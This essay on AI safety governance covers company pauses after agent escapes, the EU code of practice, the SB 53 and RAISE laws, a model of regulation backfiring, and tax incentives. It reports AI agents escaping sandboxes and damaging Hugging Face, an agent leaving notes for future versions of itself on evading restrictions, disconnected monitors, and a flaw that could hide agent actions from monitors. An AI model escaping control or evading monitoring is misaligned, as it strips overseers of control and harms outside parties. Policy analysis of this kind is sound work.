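Staff had already seen agents reach the internet in May and June, but that wasn't enough to prompt a pause. By the end of July, agents had damaged an outside company, and everyone knew whose they were. Under the budget account, this increased the harm OpenAI could expect from another escape. If an escape would set OpenAI back by 100 days, an 11-day pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of one by more than 11 percentage points. If the reaction of customers, courts and governments would raise that setback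 to 300 days, a reduction of 4 points is enough. Public attention can therefore make a company more cautious even if its leaders' concern for safety doesn't change.

The record shows the influence of staff pressure less clearly. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring say their warnings led to no new security measures. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed a public letter that summer calling for coordination on the pace of AI development, but Anthropic doesn't attribute its pauses to the signatories. Employees probably had more influence after an incident had proved them right.

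Competitive pressure was also weaker than usual because OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back work in August. In the earlier two-firm example, a company loses 10 by pausing together with its rival and 30 by pausing alone. There is no sign that the two companies coordinated. But Anthropic began looking for escapes of its own because OpenAI had disclosed one, so OpenAI's disclosure did lead Anthropic to stop work. This is stronger evidence that rivals influence each other than the spread of safety frameworks, because following OpenAI this time meant interrupting tests and training.

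Anthropic's spring measures fit this explanation less well. The company moved its engineers in April because it judged that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, and because Claude Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. No public scandal forced the decision. But the theft of its models would also have been a commercial disaster, so both safety and the company's own interests favoured the move.

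### Whether the pauses show that the frameworks work

OpenAI's supporters can point out that the company found a dangerous capability, stopped valuable work and restricted the product. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also put more computing power into understanding how its systems reason and act. The pauses led to repairs, and OpenAI responded much faster in September than in July. This looks like learning by Barkett and colleagues' test, because the rules became stricter after new information about safety.

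However, the Preparedness Framework was only partly responsible for the pauses. It required OpenAI to act on Astra, but Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The models that were involved had never been rated Critical, and the framework did not require OpenAI to monitor their tests. OpenAI concluded in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Anthropic paused because its staff had found specific faults, not because of its published promises to delay.

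eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* stresses how limited the August pause was. Most research, deployment and product work carried on, and "pacing", the companies' preferred word, can describe almost any delay. That is a fair correction to headlines about OpenAI slowing its training. But halting everything would have stopped the safety research too, and a narrow pause is better if it covers the dangerous work. The September escape suggests that OpenAI's first pause was too short or looked in the wrong places, since its agents later found flaws in services that had stayed connected throughout.

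A more serious weakness is that the companies themselves controlled the restart. After the July attack, OpenAI (2026) brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the agents had done, while METR and Redwood Research assessed the agents' behaviour and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. These groups examined the incident, but OpenAI mentioned no outside approval when it announced that its largest run had restarted. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research also found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but as of 22 October they had not verified the patches.

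Anthropic gave METR more time and wider access than OpenAI did when METR investigated Anthropic's four incidents. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, whereas METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. METR can also examine records from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The investigation could reveal whether Anthropic's conditions for resuming were strict enough, but it came too late to influence the restart.

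In November Anthropic postponed early training of its next model by six weeks, a longer delay than either of OpenAI's pauses in RL training. In August it had distinguished pacing inside a company, where leaders choose safety over speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the industry. For industry-wide pacing, it wanted governments and companies to adopt a lawful mechanism that others could verify, "as soon as possible".

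## The EU code of practice and US state laws as minimum requirements

Laws in the European Union and several American states restrict some of the decisions developers make about safety evaluations and safeguards, mostly by setting minimum requirements. A developer looking for the cheapest adequate option then has to choose one that meets those requirements. How much this improves safety depends on what the law requires.

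Suppose the invented developer with the classifier, the red team and the uplift trial is content to leave a risk of 70.

| Legal duty | Cheapest option that complies | Days | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Classifier | 2 | 70 |
| Publish a safety policy and follow it | Classifier | 2 | 70 |
| Use an outside red team | Red team | 5 | 60 |
| Leave a risk of no more than 50 | Classifier and red team | 7 | 42 |

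If the law only requires a policy, the developer writes down the standard it already had. This still helps, because the developer can't then quietly drop the classifier before a later launch. If the law requires a red team, the developer hires one and drops the classifier, since the red team alone meets the developer's own standard. The developer uses both only when the law limits the remaining risk, and that limit is the hardest of these requirements for a regulator to check.

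### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk", meaning roughly that the models are among the most capable and could cause large-scale harm. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to a small number of companies. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the Act.

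A company that signs the code must fully assess a model before putting it on the market, using tests that are at least state of the art. The code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice, so the standard rises as methods improve. A company may use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk, which leaves some room for the cheapest adequate option. The tests must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the relevant attackers could. They must also include open-ended work to find unexpected behaviour, which is difficult to do in a few days.

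Samwald and colleagues describe the resources a testing team needs in unusual detail. The team needs technical skill and knowledge of the danger being tested, for example a relevant doctorate or three years' experience. It needs access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to its chain of thought. It must also have enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

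The team must also have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse its tests. The code gives "at least 20 business days", or about four weeks, as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. Most outside testers have had less time than this. Because the figure is an example and not a fixed minimum, a company could argue that a familiar test needs less.

Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with adequate time and access. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog, notes that this requirement stayed in despite earlier discussions about removing it.

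The code also addresses the worry that the people who decide to accept a risk are often the ones waiting for the product. One way for a company to meet its duties on internal responsibility is to have a senior executive who monitors risk and does not run research or product development. But other executives may still make the launch decision. The company must send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office by the time it launches, but the code does not require it to wait for approval. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and take up to 15 more business days to send the full one.

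### The exemptions and the fines

A company can skip outside testing in two situations. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that the company knows well and has good reason to consider safe. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and must not pose any materially different danger. A company's most capable model yet will rarely meet this test, so the exemption mainly applies to smaller or cheaper models.

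Small differences could still add up. The code doesn't clearly rule out using one exempted model as the reference for the next. If each model were 2% more capable than the last and the company dismissed every increase as minor, the tenth would be about 22% more capable than the original (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). NASA came to accept more and more damage to its O-rings in a similar way. But the code requires a safety margin, and the company can't use the exemption if it has other reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen.

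The second exemption applies when a company has looked for qualified outside evaluators early enough and found none. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The search and 20 business days of testing take about eight weeks in total, which is longer than a leading model typically keeps its lead. A company can avoid most of the delay by starting its search during training. But evaluators are scarce, and a company that offers them poor terms may get few applicants. A company that uses the exemption must allow for the additional uncertainty when it judges the risk.

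Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties with fines. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Suppose complying delays a release by five days and each day costs the company €5 million, for a total of €25 million. If the company cared only about money, it would comply when it thought cutting the tests short carried more than about a 4% chance of the maximum fine (25/600).

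Even with large fines, the Commission can enforce only a standard that it is able to apply. Samwald and colleagues leave each company to define its own measurable tiers of risk and justify which risks are acceptable, though the company may not go ahead with a model whose risk it judges unacceptable. The code therefore sets an outside standard for the quality of the tests but not for how much risk may remain after them. In the example, the code would require the developer to use the red team, and perhaps to give it more time, but the developer could still argue for a threshold of 70.

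### Publishing a policy and following it

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first American state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Large developers must publish and implement a safety framework, publish reports on their models, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) adds that they must update the framework every year and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk.

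A developer must describe in its framework how it approaches matters such as "incorporating national standards", according to a summary of the bill on Plural Policy. It doesn't have to meet any particular standard for how long or how well it tests. The penalty is also small, at up to $1 million per violation. A developer that loses €5 million for each day of delay would lose more from one day's delay than from one fine, so the law probably depends more on embarrassment and the threat of other lawsuits than on the penalty.

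New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. Large developers must publish how they manage severe risks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, instead of the 15 days that California normally allows. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An audit could reveal that a company is ignoring its policy before an accident happens. But if the auditor only checks whether a company follows its own policy, a company with a weak policy can pass. At the current pace, about seven models would also take the lead between annual audits.

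Laws of this kind depend on how clearly a company has written its own rules. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the model it had rated High for cybersecurity as a precaution. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards to keep such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without them.

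OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, which it said required the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous, and Fortune notes that OpenAI had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. Because the clarification came out with the launch that depended on it, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had always read the rule this way or adopted that reading because of the launch.

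A regulator could discourage ambiguous promises by interpreting them against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts. But companies would then have a reason to promise less. Rules that make companies follow their own policies generally have this problem, because the company with the most ambitious policy faces the greatest legal risk.

### How OpenAI turned the rules into a framework

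In May 2026, less than four months after the accusation, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties. The company said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks and included practices that went beyond the law. The new document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it must have under the EU code.

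Keeping the two frameworks separate is practical because each law has its own definitions and OpenAI can change its internal methods without rewriting a legal document. But the separation may also make it easier for California to enforce the promises in the new framework than the stricter ones in the old one. There is no evidence that OpenAI separated them for this reason. A company that misleads the public about its other policies could also still break the law.

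Much of the framework comes directly from the code. OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for each of three risks: cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and loss of control. For every model it releases, it writes down why the risk is acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. It assesses the whole framework at least once a year and, for the EU, plans how to correct any failure to follow it. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes.

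OpenAI's definition of its second tier for biological and chemical weapons is stricter than it needed to be. A model reaches that tier if it gives novices meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a competitor's careless release can't make OpenAI's model look harmless by comparison. Google DeepMind, by contrast, takes into account what other companies already offer.

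In other places the framework seems to fall short of the code. It covers only the four kinds of risk that the code makes compulsory, although the code also asks companies to consider others, such as risks to public mental health. For one of the four, the use of AI to manipulate people on a large scale, the code requires measurable tiers and tests, but the framework contains no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it, and it may be right. OpenAI also writes that it "may" seek advice from outside experts, while the code requires outside testing unless an exemption applies.

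These gaps don't prove a breach. The AI Office receives the full framework, which may include tiers that the public summary leaves out, and OpenAI does use outside testers. OpenAI says it aims to meet "baseline legal requirements", and the summary shows how little a company with that aim has to commit to in public.

A template could make compliance take even less work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model policy for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53. It saves a small developer weeks of drafting, and a company that omits part of it can expect to be asked why. But a company could copy the text without creating the tests and teams it describes.

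### What the rules covered in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face showed another limit of these rules. The research prototype behind most of the attack was never going to be released, so a launch requirement would not have applied to it. The EU code requires its full assessment before a model goes on the market, with lighter checks during development. OpenAI's framework applies to models it has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight.

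The rules on incidents are broader. Under the EU code, a company must report a serious cyberattack within five days of learning that its model was involved, and later submit a root cause analysis. This could give regulators part of what METR wanted from fuller investigations, but the company writes the analysis itself. Because the deadline starts only when the company learns of its model's involvement, it also gives the company no reason to search more thoroughly for incidents. OpenAI didn't learn that its agents were responsible until about a week after the attack.

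On 4 August 2026 a group of states told OpenAI in a letter that it "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection law. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quotes accounts of earlier warnings. According to these accounts, an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions. Monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests, and employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several tests running at once. The letter is an accusation rather than a finding, and it relies on other people's accounts. It shows that a company can face legal action over unsafe testing even where no AI law sets a standard for it. But developers can learn little in advance from such general laws about which precautions are enough.

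### When a low minimum makes things worse

A minimum requirement can also reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it, for instance for hospitals. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The developer then invests in performance and safety, and the specialist adds to both. They share the revenue, but if either drops out, both get nothing.

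In the safety part of one of their examples, each unit of safety in the final product brings in 1 unit of revenue, which the two companies split equally. Each company pays the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Without a minimum, each adds 0.25, because any more would cost it more than its half of the added revenue. The product's safety level is then 0.5, and each company earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875 from safety.

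Suppose the law requires the specialist to reach 0.4, less than the market already provides. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist must still reach 0.4 alone, and the developer receives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 without spending anything. This is more than 0.1875, so the developer stops investing in safety and the level falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has that effect.

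| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Final safety | Developer's gain | Specialist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| 0.3 | None | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A minimum of 0.6 for the specialist alone raises safety, but the specialist has to do all the safety work. It stays in the market only because it also earns money from performance. With minimums for both, each company earns more than it would without regulation. Each wanted to invest more if the other did too, but neither could trust the other to do so until the law required it.

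Laufer and colleagues prove that both effects occur in a wide range of cases with this kind of cost, if the companies would invest in both safety and performance even without a minimum. A low minimum can't backfire when it applies only to the general-purpose developer, or when the market would otherwise have provided no safety.

### Which assumptions fit frontier developers

The model's order of events fits the industry well, since developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train an AI system before other businesses build products with it. The EU code and SB 53 apply mainly to general-purpose developers, and the model predicts that rules for those developers won't backfire. Backfiring is a greater risk with laws that put most of the burden on the businesses that use AI. The law firm Latham & Watkins contrasts SB 53 with Colorado's AI Act, which covers both developers and deployers of high-risk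 systems. A law that covers both is less likely to backfire if its requirements for developers are strong enough that they can't leave the work to their customers.

The assumption that one company can make up for another's neglect fits less well. A specialist such as a hospital can check a chatbot's medical advice, but it can't stop somebody from stealing the model's weights or prevent an agent from escaping during training. The specialist may even weaken the developer's safeguards by training the model further, a possibility that Laufer and colleagues mention but leave out of their formal model. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell finished products, so they often act as both developer and specialist.

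The model also assumes that customers pay for safety and that companies obey the minimum. Customers have a reason to pay for reliable answers, but much less reason to pay for protection against a pandemic that would mostly harm other people. The market might provide so little of this protection that almost any minimum would help. The model's biggest omission is competition, because it includes only one general-purpose developer.

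A low minimum could still reduce safety at a frontier developer in a way that the model leaves out. Suppose the developer's own limit is 50 and the law sets the limit at 60. Managers who want to launch sooner can now argue that 60 is safe because the law allows it, and propose using the red team alone, which takes two days less than using both the red team and the classifier. A company that treats the legal minimum as its target would leave a risk of 60 instead of 42. A regulator can reduce this danger by stating that meeting the minimum doesn't prove a model safe. The EU code's drafters made a similar statement.

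### Why a minimum can help the careful company

The main argument for minimum requirements is that a delay hurts a company less when its rivals have to delay too, as in the two-firm example. A developer that alone gives its testers 20 business days uses up more than half the time a leading model typically stays on top, but it keeps its place if all its rivals have to do the same.

A legal minimum equalises costs between companies only if it is higher than what the least careful company already does and that company can't avoid it. The EU code does fairly well on the first condition, because its figure for testing time is well above common practice. It does worse on the second, because a company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act but can propose its own way to comply, and a company that keeps a model out of the EU may avoid the duties altogether. Laws that make companies follow their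 own policies do little to equalise costs, since the least careful company can write the least demanding policy.

Minimum requirements also add work for companies that already test well. These companies have to document their testing in the required form, and the staff who write the reports may be the same experts who would otherwise run more tests. This is a reason to keep the paperwork short, but a weak argument against a minimum standard for testing, which these companies already meet.

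### Paying companies to be safer

Governments can also use incentives to encourage safety. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes tax credits for safety research and for customers who buy certified AI systems, priority in government contracts for safer companies, and public prizes for safety work. Arbel argues that this approach is more realistic in the United States than strict rules, because politicians wouldn't have to restrict American companies, and that it could produce better safety methods for later laws to require.

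Arbel models the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged rich drug companies to work on rare diseases they had neglected. AI companies also have plenty of money, so the credit is meant to change how they spend it. He gives the example of OpenAI, which promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave it only 1% to 2%.

A research credit would let a developer with a fixed safety budget do more safety work, but a developer looking for the cheapest adequate option would keep the savings. The credit would also help more in paying for expensive monitoring than in giving a red team another week before launch.

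Governments would also struggle to tell safety research from ordinary research. *Safetywashing* found that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. Arbel accepts this concern and wants audits, but thinks it would be irrational for companies to design elaborate schemes to divert modest subsidies. However, a company could claim the credit without an elaborate scheme, for work it was going to do anyway, such as making its models follow instructions better.

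A credit for customers avoids part of this problem because it rewards certified products rather than spending. If a developer sells $1 billion of AI services a year and buyers of certified systems get a 10% tax credit, certification could be worth up to $100 million a year to the developer, through higher prices or more sales. That would give the developer a reason to meet the certifier's standard even if its own were lower, and the same would apply to foreign companies that want American customers. But as with a legal minimum, someone still has to write the standard and check that products meet it. Arbel suggests starting with basic criteria and updating them once or twice a year, which may be too slow for some models.

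Government contracts could be easier to use because the buyer can set conditions and inspect the product. Prizes are cheaper, but the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. Arbel cites an American workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industry's average, but workplaces that were already safe may be more likely to join.

These rewards are most effective for companies that already want to be safer but need help justifying the cost, and least effective for companies that can earn more by launching early than by winning certification. If the developer in the example could make $150 million by skipping the certified tests, the $100 million credit wouldn't persuade it to run them, but a rule backed by a large enough fine might.
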